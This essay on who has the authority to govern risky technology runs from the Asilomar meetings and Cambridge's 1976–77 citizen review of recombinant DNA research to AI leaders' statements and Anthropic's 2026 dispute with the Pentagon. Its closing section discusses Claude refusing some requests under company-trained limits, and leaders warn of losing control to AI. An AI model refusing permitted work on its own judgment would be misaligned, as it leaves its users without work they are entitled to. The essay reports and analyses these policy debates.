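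Others think the danger is too much public debate. McElheny (2015), in *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”*, looks back on the conference, which he covered for the *New York Times*, as the start of a precarious time for biology. He warns that irrationality could derail the debate on gene editing, and cites Congress's bans on funding stem cell research as an example of interference. But many people opposed that research because they thought destroying embryos was wrong, and scientists have no special authority to dismiss that moral view as a mistake.

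Hurlbut may also understate the importance of the rules. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, writes that the 1975 biosafety protocols are still in force in the United States and have greatly influenced regulation elsewhere. Most recombinant DNA work now faces few restrictions, but laboratories still match their precautions to the hazard.

### The anniversary meeting of 2025

About 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar from 23 to 26 February 2025 for a conference called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a post on the science and society blog Making Science Public, compares the two meetings. The organizers of the 2025 meeting had evidently listened to critics of the 1975 one. Participants included social scientists, ethicists, artists, government and industry representatives, early-career researchers and indigenous organizations.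 Five groups discussed biological weapons, artificial intelligence, the release of engineered organisms, "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in living things) and the future of biotechnology more generally.

This meeting produced 27 "entreaties", which its organizers defined as humble but urgent requests for engagement. Some were written proposals, and others were videos or AI-simulated debates. A subset of the participants prepared each one, and it needed the support of only 10 percent of participants to be published. In August 2026, Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published an analysis that sorted the 27 into six themes, including regulation, data and community.

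According to the blog post, the scientists of 1975 made a promise that the NIH could turn into rules, while the participants of 2025 only asked other people to act. The post describes the many voices of 2025 as more honest than a forced consensus, but harder to hold to account. The contrast is useful, but it goes too far in suggesting that regulators can do nothing with a request, since governments often act on petitions. Unlike the 1975 statement, though, the entreaties offer no evidence that most of a field would go along with the rules.

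The comparison also weakly supports the view that Asilomar succeeded in 1975 because its agenda was narrow, but the two meetings differed in other ways. In 1975 a moratorium was in force, and scientists could not resume their work until they had agreed on something. In 2025 nobody was waiting for a decision, and the organizers did not ask for one statement from the whole meeting.

Greater variety did not satisfy the critics. While the meeting was in session, civil society groups, scientists and academics issued an open statement challenging the democratic legitimacy of any conclusions or policy proposals the meeting might produce. According to GMWatch, the signatory groups work on farming, pesticides, ecology, human genetics and science in the public interest. Tina Stevens and Stuart Newman of the Alliance for Humane Biotechnology, one of those groups, say the 1975 conference set the precedent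 that scientists would "regulate themselves". The statement also cites COVID-19 as a pandemic that tighter controls on virus research might have prevented. It calls a laboratory origin "plausible", but the origin of the virus remains in dispute.

The objection has less force against the entreaties than against the 1975 statement, because the entreaties are not binding. But it does identify a problem that inviting more people cannot fix. Artists and indigenous organizations brought views that the scientists of 1975 never heard, but the conveners still chose the guests and the form of the discussion, and the guests did not answer to anyone outside. The blog post similarly concludes that the public was mainly an audience at both meetings and rarely helped define what responsibility should mean. In 1976, the city of Cambridge had given some of its residents a larger role.

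## The Cambridge city hearings and the citizens' review board, 1976–1977

On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, met to consider whether anyone should do recombinant DNA research in the city. Nobody on the council was a biologist. Harvard and MIT both wanted to do the research and had to send their scientists to city hall to argue for it.

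### How the city found out

Harvard planned to convert part of its Biological Laboratories into a laboratory rated P3, the second-strictest of the NIH's four levels of physical containment. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the university told its neighbors little about the plan. In February it placed a classified notice in a local newspaper for a public meeting about space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids". The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came.

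Several Harvard biologists objected on safety grounds, and one said he would move his offices if the university built the laboratory. Some of the worried scientists invited a city councilor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a university committee review the plan. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story titled "Biohazards at Harvard", which one of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed.

Vellucci's voters lived mainly in industrial East Cambridge, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work. He had also fought Harvard for years, and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. Asked in the article about local residents, the chair of Harvard's biohazards committee said that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world". The city manager said the city had no need to get involved because nobody had raised a health issue.

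### Two hearings and a halt

High school students opened the June hearing by singing "This Land Is Your Land", and protesters carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". Vellucci warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. He also asked sensible questions, such as whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an empty part of the country than in a P3 one in a crowded city. When he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if it happened in his own town, the dean said he would sympathize with the mayor.

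Councilors wanted to hear that there was no risk. The scientists answered with probabilities, which were poorly received, according to the local news site Cambridge Day. Jonathan King of MIT, one of the critics who had written to the Asilomar conference, told the council that anyone who promised "absolutely no danger" was the last person he would trust with his health. Councilor Saundra Graham thought scientists must be badly divided if politicians, who were "known to make crazy decisions", had to settle the matter for them.

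At a second meeting in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. According to Science for the People, the moratorium covered only experiments at the P3 and P4 levels, although Scheffler describes it as a halt to all recombinant DNA work. Harvard and MIT agreed to comply. The council extended the halt by three months, and then by another 30 days. The halt set MIT back more than Harvard, because MIT already had a P3 laboratory and Harvard's was unfinished.

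It was unclear how far a city could go in regulating research. Massachusetts law let towns act against threats to public health, but Boston and Somerville later doubted that this power covered genetic research. In the 1980s the state's highest court upheld a Cambridge ban on testing toxic chemicals and ruled that local health rules could be stricter than federal ones.

### Choosing the board

The council also asked for a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter of 6 August (City of Cambridge, 1976), City Manager James Sullivan explained how he had chosen its members. He rejected some people's proposal for a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected others' proposal for a panel of scientists, because the disagreement was among scientists and it would be hard to find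 a knowledgeable one without a settled view.

He chose residents "from different walks of life" instead. They included a former mayor who ran a business, a former councilor, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a public health nurse and a doctor certified in infectious diseases. They were "lay" members in that they did no research of this kind, though some knew a good deal about disease. Not all of them were new to the dispute. Scheffler describes Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, later a historian of the controversy, as aligned with Science for the People.

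Sullivan first appointed nine people, with the city's health commissioner as chair. By January the board had eight members and the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, was chairing it, probably because the commissioner had left his post.

Sullivan limited the board's job to considering whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge and reviewing the NIH guidelines, the ways of checking that laboratories followed them, and the plans for accidents such as fires. The board could hire consultants, ask for laboratory designs, and request reports from the universities' own biohazard committees.

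### A hundred hours

The board met twice a week for about four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberated for 25 hours. The members acted like a jury, listening to scientists on each side. They wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the work was safe for the city. No laboratory could literally meet that standard, and in practice they asked what extra precautions would make the remaining risk acceptable.

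Researchers tried to win public support. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist who later won a Nobel Prize, recalled setting up counters in the street and bringing council representatives into the laboratories. A group of residents who opposed the research wrote to a newspaper that a nuclear accident would at least be swift and merciful, while death from a DNA experiment might be slow.

The board recommended unanimously that P3 research go ahead with added safeguards. In its January 1977 report to the council, it wrote that decisions about risks and benefits should not be made within "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". It also claimed an advantage over scientists because it lacked an "empathy factor", meaning that its members had not worried that universities might lose grants or that researchers might leave town.

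Scientists on both sides of the debate praised the board. *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's *Harvard Crimson* report on the January meeting, quotes George Wald, a Nobel-winning opponent of the research, as saying that the members had done "a highly successful job educating" themselves. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed but thought one of the safeguards was stricter than necessary.

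### How the ordinance differed from the NIH guidelines

On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). It made the NIH guidelines law in the city and added to them:

- The rules applied to everyone, including companies that took no federal money.
- Every P3 experiment had to use bacteria and plasmids or phages that met at least the EK2 standard, meaning that almost none would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH allowed some P3 work with hardier strains.
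- Nobody could do an experiment that the NIH rated as more hazardous than P3 with EK2, which ruled out all P4 work.
- If the NIH relaxed its rating of an experiment, a new Cambridge Biohazards Committee had to approve the change before it took effect in the city.
- Laboratories had to train all staff, test new organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to detect laboratory bacteria in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses.
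- Each institution's own biohazards committee needed a representative of the technicians and a community member whom the city's health board approved.

The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories. Vellucci had proposed banning the research entirely. After that failed, he voted for the ordinance. But he also filed an affidavit recording his opposition, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

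The EK2 rule shows how well the board had understood the guidelines. Hayes explained that members expected the NIH to move some P4 experiments down to P3 laboratories, and wanted weakened bacteria to make up for the lost protection. They took the idea from a University of Michigan study. Hayes was too optimistic in thinking that the rule would cause researchers little trouble. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organizers, complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade experiments the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. But the city's new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, thought that if biologists lacked safe enough organisms, they had a reason to create them.

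### The research left, and the companies came

Some work moved elsewhere. Harvard biologists borrowed bench space at MIT and at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, where Thomas Maniatis worked under tighter containment. Gilbert did key cloning experiments at Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare laboratory. Biogen, the company he helped found in 1978, built its first laboratories in Europe.

Biogen then wanted an American laboratory near Harvard and MIT. Its executives knew that Cambridge had stricter rules than other cities, but they found no suitable site in Somerville, and officials in Malden seemed uneasy. One executive wrote that in Cambridge the battle had already been fought, while the surrounding towns were unpredictable. When Biogen approached the city in 1980, it pointed out that a 1978 ordinance had repealed the DNA rules by mistake. Biogen then helped the city write new ones.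 It agreed to inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted an annual permit review because it feared the city might shut down a building that had cost millions. In April 1981 the council passed the revised ordinance 8–1, with Vellucci against.

Another firm, the Genetics Institute, learned the same lesson by trying places without rules. Its founder told Somerville that he would be willing to swallow anything the laboratory made, but the aldermen would not issue a permit. In Boston the firm faced hundreds of angry residents. It settled in Cambridge in 1982, when the city badly wanted jobs and tax revenue. The firm's chief executive recalled Vellucci telling him privately, "I'm going to roast you" in public, "but don't worry I want you here."

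About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge, and the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) still requires all users to follow the NIH guidelines. Scheffler argues that settled rules helped the industry grow, because banks that financed laboratories feared sudden public opposition more than inspections. His evidence from company letters is good, but it mainly explains why firms chose Cambridge over nearby towns. The firms wanted to be near the universities in any case, and the industry also grew quickly in California, where companies often sought out lenient towns. Scheffler concedes in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) that economists have little enthusiasm for the idea that regulation can anchor an industry.

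### Why the state and federal bills failed

Many towns followed Cambridge's example. Scheffler counts ninety communities in the Boston area alone that had passed rules on recombinant DNA by 2024. Several state and federal attempts to regulate the research failed in the 1970s. In California, Governor Jerry Brown backed a bill that The Press's *One city's concern* (1977) called tougher than any earlier proposal, but it never became law. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977. Norton Zinder, who had helped call for the moratorium three years earlier, lobbied against it with other biologists, and Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it as a restriction on academic freedom.

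In Congress, Senator Edward Kennedy first proposed a commission to study new scientific developments, including recombinant DNA. The Senate passed the proposal in May 1976, but it died in the House, according to Spivak, Cohen and Adashi in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*. His next bill would have created a national commission to license laboratories, send inspectors and fine violators up to $10,000 a day. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that six of the commission's eleven members would have come from outside biology.

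Many biologists had asked Congress for a law that spring because they wanted one national standard instead of a different rule in every town. They turned against the bill once they saw it, and feared it would let cities and states impose even stricter limits. The journalist Walter Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted the irony that some of those who had first raised the alarm now thought the work safe and were lobbying against strict controls.

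Harvard lobbied hard for a clause that would let federal rules override local ones. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* says the university withdrew its support from a House bill by Paul Rogers when an amendment weakened the bill's language on federal standards. Harley Staggers, who chaired the full committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft another. McElheny blames the bill's death partly on hostility between Rogers and Staggers. Kennedy put off action in September 1977, and the NIH soon began to relax its rules. Rogers's subcommittee also considered a milder measure, which Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* described as a two-year extension of the NIH's safety requirements to private work. That measure also failed.

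People therefore opposed the bills for several reasons, while the supporters' main argument weakened each year as new evidence made the bacteria look less dangerous. Cambridge may also have weakened the case for the bills, because local government looked less frightening to biologists after a city that had threatened a ban adopted rules close to the NIH's.

### Judging a technical risk

Cambridge is good evidence that people without specialist training can judge a technical question about safety. The board's members learned enough to find a weak point in the federal rules and propose a sensible fix, and they earned the respect of experts who disagreed with each other. It matters less that they reached much the same conclusion as the NIH, because the danger turned out to be slight and even a careless board would probably have done no harm by approving the research.

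The board members also had unusually good conditions. They had months to work, and because of the halt, nobody could present them with a finished experiment. Leading scientists on both sides lived nearby and were eager to persuade them. Experts had already written detailed rules, and amending these was much easier than starting from nothing. A panel with only a weekend, or one that could hear only from the companies involved, might do far worse.

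Unlike the scientists at Asilomar, the board had a mandate, because a city manager who answered to elected councilors had appointed it and the council could accept or reject its advice. But the board kept to the question Sullivan had set, writing that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were "beyond the scope of our charge". Harvard's George Church, who took part in the early research, says that people in Cambridge worried almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse, as the Asilomar participants had. Cambridge had broadened the group that decided by asking citizens instead of biologists, but the citizens considered almost as narrow a range of questions.

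Some critics thought that even the safety question had no neutral answer. *Dealing With Experts*, a 1977 Science for the People article, argued that scientists whose careers depended on quick results might be too optimistic about the risks. The board's point about the "empathy factor" partly answered this complaint. But people who do not care whether researchers lose time or leave town will tend to treat delay as harmless, and Baltimore's letter shows that it was not.

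The bigger limit was that the council answered only to the people of Cambridge, while an escaped germ could have spread to neighboring towns, and perhaps everywhere. The council also could not stop anyone from doing the work elsewhere. Ackermann, whom Dalton quotes, predicted that scientists barred from their laboratories would carry on "in their basements in Belmont", a suburb a few miles away. If the hazard had been real and able to spread, strict local rules would mostly have changed where an outbreak began. Only national or international rules could have dealt with that, and Congress had just failed to pass any.

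### The fiftieth anniversary

In June 2026 actors restaged the hearing in the same council chamber, in a play called *No Recombination Without Representation*. In GBH News' *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), the science historian Luis Campos of Rice University, who helped create the play, says Vellucci wanted to stop Harvard and MIT from doing whatever they liked in a city of working people. David Clem, a councilor in 1976, recalls that appointing a board took the issue away from grandstanding politicians and slowed everything down. He says the council only ruled out germ warfare research in P4 laboratories and held private work to NIH standards. His account omits the EK2 rule and the city committee. Clem later made his career developing buildings for biotechnology firms. King, still a critic, wishes the rules had been stronger but calls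 them a step forward for public health.

Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day that he admired the scientists for pausing their work, but he remembered that residents took the pause as an admission of guilt. The scientists had not expected this. Sam Lipson, who now chairs the city's biosafety committee, advises people talking to the public to "lead with the information and the desire to learn more."

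Campos also published an essay on the hearing in *Science*. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* presents it as a guide to who should have a say over artificial intelligence and gene editing. Campos himself makes the more modest claim that audiences may have AI or the pandemic in mind, and that people weigh the prospects and risks of new technologies in familiar ways. The MIT Museum's *Existential Risk, Emerging Technology, and Democracy*, a symposium on 12 June, also set the debate beside current arguments about AI and synthetic biology. The comparison is fair on whether ordinary people can follow such arguments. It is weaker on enforcement, because Harvard needed the city's permission to build a laboratory in Cambridge, while a company can train an AI system in one place and offer it almost anywhere.

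## What AI company leaders say about their own authority

Unlike the Harvard biologists, American AI companies need hardly anyone's permission for their work, and interviewers have begun to ask their leaders what gives them the right to decide. In November 2025 Anderson Cooper of *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and gave this as one reason he favors regulation. Rogelberg (2026) reports the exchange in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*.

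### Disclaimers from 2016 to 2026

Altman, who runs OpenAI, had made the same complaint about himself nine years earlier. In 2016, when he co-chaired OpenAI and headed the start-up investor Y Combinator, he told Tad Friend, who profiled him for *The New Yorker*, that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. If he weren't involved, he said, he would be asking "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" OpenAI never held the election. *Sam Altman, then and now* (Marcus, 2024) quotes the remark alongside OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of a safety committee that included Altman.

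OpenAI had a different check on its leaders, a nonprofit board that its founders required to put humanity's safety before the company's success, according to beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, drawing on a later *New Yorker* article. In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg conference that no one person should be trusted with the technology and that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him that November. More than 700 of roughly 750 employees threatened to quit unless the directors resigned and brought him back, Fortune (2023) reported, and within days he had returned and most of the directors had left. Like Altman, the directors had no mandate from the public, but they were the only people with a formal duty to overrule him on humanity's behalf.

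Altman's later disclaimers mostly concern governments. In a speech in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he called the democratization of AI "the only fair and safe path forward" and said that centralizing it in one company or country could lead to ruin. He said that people would need power as well as tools and wealth, and that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He also said that early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that people would probably need superintelligence to work out how to govern it fairly. If he is right, the companies will have to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to share control of it, which makes it hard to hold them to the promise of democracy.

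In February 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggested an international research center for advanced AI modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He also suggested an agency to monitor unsafe projects and a body representing many countries to oversee both.

### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting France had convened. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to their people had to shape them. He also warned, without identifying anyone, about those who claim to be AI's only trustworthy steward, because that belief can serve "to justify almost anything else", according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council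 of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026).

Amodei called for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious incidents. He said that no leader, company or nation could manage the danger alone. He also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure each system it releases is safe, as quoted in Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). That promise leaves Anthropic to judge how much slowing is necessary and what counts as safe, although some companies did pause parts of their work that year.

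The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the council not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, arguing that the companies had chosen it. Each company does choose to take part, but the race would continue if one dropped out, which is why Bengio wanted governments to agree on binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* gives the fullest account of his reply.

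Governments disagreed about whether to take the authority the two men were offering. The British and French foreign ministers wanted rules, and China's ambassador called for stronger regulation. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to cooperate mainly by sharing best practices. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

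### Why they say they should build it

The same leaders also give reasons for staying in charge, most commonly that someone worse would otherwise do it. In May 2015, Altman wrote in an email to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for companies that care about safety to be among the leaders. Amodei, who left OpenAI with six colleagues to start Anthropic in 2021, told CBS News that AI is an experiment on which Anthropic is trying to put "bumpers or guardrails". Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, started his own company, xAI, in 2023 after deciding that neither OpenAI nor Google could be trusted with the truth.

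Each of these founders may have been sincere, and one or more may have been right. But the argument for having one careful company at the frontier has helped produce several, each of which gives the others a reason to hurry. The argument also can't be checked, because nobody can observe what Google would have done without OpenAI, or OpenAI without Anthropic.

In a July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", Mark Zuckerberg of Meta criticized others in the industry for wanting to direct the technology centrally toward automating all valuable work, and said Meta would put the power in people's hands. Meta would still choose what to build and whom to give it to, and the letter says the company will have to be careful about what it releases openly.

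The leaders also claim to know the risks best. Amodei does this most openly, and mostly about his own company's models. Altman's claims for OpenAI tend to be about strategy. In New Delhi he said that OpenAI's practice of releasing stronger systems step by step, so that society has time to adjust, had worked surprisingly well so far. He also presented OpenAI as favoring decentralized power over unilateral control. He gave a less generous motive in an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Simon Willison posted on his weblog in July 2026. Altman proposed releasing a small model that people could run on their own computers, partly to discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

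### Their estimates of catastrophe

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some leaders have since put numbers on the danger:

- Amodei said in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization might be 10 to 25 percent. In September 2025 he gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".
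- Musk said in March 2024 that there was perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of AI ending humanity, and that the likely benefits outweighed it.
- Hassabis declined to give a number in July 2025 because it would imply a precision that nobody has. He called the risk non-zero and probably non-negligible.

Altman has usually described the danger without giving a percentage. He told the Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Zuckerberg mentions new safety concerns in his letter but does not estimate their likelihood.

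These are guesses about different outcomes, since "really, really badly" could cover outcomes well short of extinction. Still, Amodei's 25 percent is about eighty thousand times the three-in-a-million chance of burning the atmosphere that Arthur Compton reportedly treated as his limit for the first bomb test.

The leaders would call the comparison unfair. Compton could prevent the whole risk by canceling the test, while Amodei's figure covers everything that companies and governments might do with AI, and he thinks that Anthropic lowers it. The relevant number would then be how much his own company changes the risk, and none of the leaders has published such an estimate for their company. Even if Anthropic lowers the total, someone still has to accept the part of the risk that its own models add. In July 2025, when Musk presented a new model, he said he had come to terms with the possibility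 that AI would turn out badly, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Musk can accept that risk for himself, but his company's models also expose other people to it.

### The disclaimers beside those of 1945

Several of these statements resemble what physicists wrote in June and July 1945:

| 1945 | 2025–2026 | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| The Scientific Panel: scientists have "no proprietary rights" in the use of atomic energy | Amodei, on who elected him: "No one. Honestly, no one" | The Panel's members owned no part of the bomb. Amodei's company owns its models and can sell or withhold them |
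| The Panel: "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems | Amodei, on whether Anthropic knows better than the Pentagon: "We don't", though it is "a good judge" of what its models can do reliably | The Panel gave its advice without technical findings. Amodei kept a technical claim and used it to refuse a customer |
| Teller: the "accident" of having made the bomb should not give its makers a voice in its use | Altman: decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" | Teller gave up his voice, at least in principle. The word "alone" keeps one for the companies |

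Fermi, Oppenheimer and their colleagues in 1945 also had no financial stake in the decision. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, and OpenAI at an estimated $500 billion. Amodei said on a podcast that month that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that its safety work made this harder. This doesn't make his disclaimers insincere, but it means that when he decides whether to release a model, he is weighing a public risk against his own company's survival.

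The biggest difference is who ends up making the decision. When the Panel disclaimed competence, the choice about Japan stayed with officials who already held that power and were eager to use it. When Altman says that governments must decide, the American government mostly declines, so the decision returns to him. A physicist could stay out of the matter by saying nothing, but the head of an AI company cannot, because training the next model and holding it back are both choices.

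That is a fair excuse for making a decision, but it doesn't justify whichever decision they make. An owner who really thought he lacked the authority to decide could give up some of his power without waiting for a treaty, for instance by letting an outside body veto releases. The elected board that Altman proposed in 2016 would have done something like that.

### What came of asking the public

The companies have experimented with public input on a smaller scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI model's behavior, using an online tool that groups people by how they vote. Anthropic normally trains its models on a list of principles it calls a constitution. It wrote a second constitution from the public's statements, which overlapped with its own by about half, and trained a small model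 on each. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test. Anthropic did not switch its product to the public's constitution, but the following year it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to Claude 3's constitution.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic methods for setting rules for AI, and in January 2024 it announced a team of its own to build on their work. In August 2025, it reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people in various countries about how its models should behave. The respondents mostly agreed with OpenAI's existing rules. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some rules and kept others.

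These exercises had real results and suggest that ordinary people can write sensible rules for a chatbot, much as the Cambridge review board did for laboratory safety. But they gave the public much less power than Cambridge did, because the Cambridge council could have forbidden the research. Anthropic's and OpenAI's participants could only make suggestions, and each company set the questions and decided which suggestions to adopt. Neither company asked participants whether it should build a more powerful model, or how much risk of catastrophe they would accept.

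### Binding law

Rules that apply to every company would answer Cooper's question better than surveys, since voters elect legislators. The leaders have a mixed record on supporting such rules. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to plan against catastrophic harm and answer for it in court. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should be federal. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill's enforcement, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it, and in 2025 he signed a milder transparency law that Anthropic had endorsed.

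Anthropic has also campaigned in public for regulation. In June 2025 Amodei argued in the *New York Times* against a Senate provision to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation and opposes groups that OpenAI's investors fund. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", writing that it was scaring legislators with dubious studies so that they would regulate open-source models out of existence. His charge gives legislators a reason to get their facts about the danger from someone other than the companies, but a rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public.

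Altman returned to the subject of rules in 2026, mostly international ones. In a July op-ed in the *Financial Times* he proposed a US-led forum of governments and independent experts that would set standards, assess risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Offering access in return for compliance might work on countries without strong models of their own, but it would work less well on a rival that can build them.

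### Anthropic's refusal of unrestricted military use

All of these leaders say that elected governments should decide, but in early 2026 Anthropic refused to accept a decision that a government tried to make.

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September, the department insisted on using Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all but two of its restrictions, those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This comes from Anthropic's court filing, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept the department's terms, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's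 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Amodei refused on the 26th. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and gave a different kind of reason for each of the two exceptions. On weapons that choose and attack targets without a human, he argued mainly that today's AI is not reliable enough, though he allowed that such weapons might one day be critical for national defense. Anthropic is well placed to judge AI's reliability. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble scattered data, which the government may legally buy, into a full picture of anyone's life, and that this is legal only because the law has not caught up. He may well be right, but that is a political judgment, and running an AI company gives him no more authority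 to make it than any other citizen has.

The Pentagon called Anthropic's CEO a "liar" with a "God complex" (Nolan, 2026). On the 27th, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon.

Amodei defended himself that evening in an interview with CBS News (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Jo Ling Kent asked why Americans should trust a private company's chief executive with such decisions rather than their own government. He replied that a company may choose what it sells, and that the department could buy from someone else. He agreed that this was Congress's job in the long run, but said that Congress is slow and "we are the ones who see this technology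 on the front line", so for now Anthropic had to "draw a line in the sand".

In 1945 Franck's committee claimed a duty to speak on much the same ground, because its members were among the few citizens who knew of a danger. But Franck could only write to Stimson, whereas Amodei could withhold the product. Kent objected that if AI keeps moving this fast, Congress will never catch up and a stopgap would become permanent. Amodei answered that the issues are few and that "there's only catching up once". His answer is plausible for surveillance, which one good law might settle, but less so for AI in general, where, by his own account, new abilities keep arriving.

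On 5 March Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, announced that Anthropic would sue, and apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post. He repeated that operational decisions belong to the military and said that Anthropic's exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. In his February statement he had written that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), judges later relied on evidence that Claude would not answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had told officials its terms did not allow an operation they were considering. Both accounts could be true if, say, the company was only answering a question about what its terms allowed. Even so, the case shows how quickly applying a rule about broad areas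 of use can mean giving an opinion on a specific plan.

Two courts then ruled in opposite ways under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mostly for Anthropic and called the designation "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had misunderstood how its technology works (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). Her ruling left the department free to change suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader procurement law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the judges held that the law is about "what Anthropic does, not why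 Anthropic does it". The majority also thought that Anthropic was excluded for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026).

Anthropic claimed less authority by refusing than either side's language suggests. The refusal did not stop the government from surveilling anyone or building any weapon, since other suppliers were available, and no one needs a mandate to decline to take part in something they think is wrong. The Pentagon has a stronger argument about the product than about principle. A general who buys an aircraft can use it as he likes, but Anthropic trains its limits into Claude, and a customer who depends on the model in combat may not discover a limit until Claude refuses. This is a good reason to buy a different model, but it doesn't justify punishing Anthropic for refusing, if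 Judge Lin is right that the company was punished for that.

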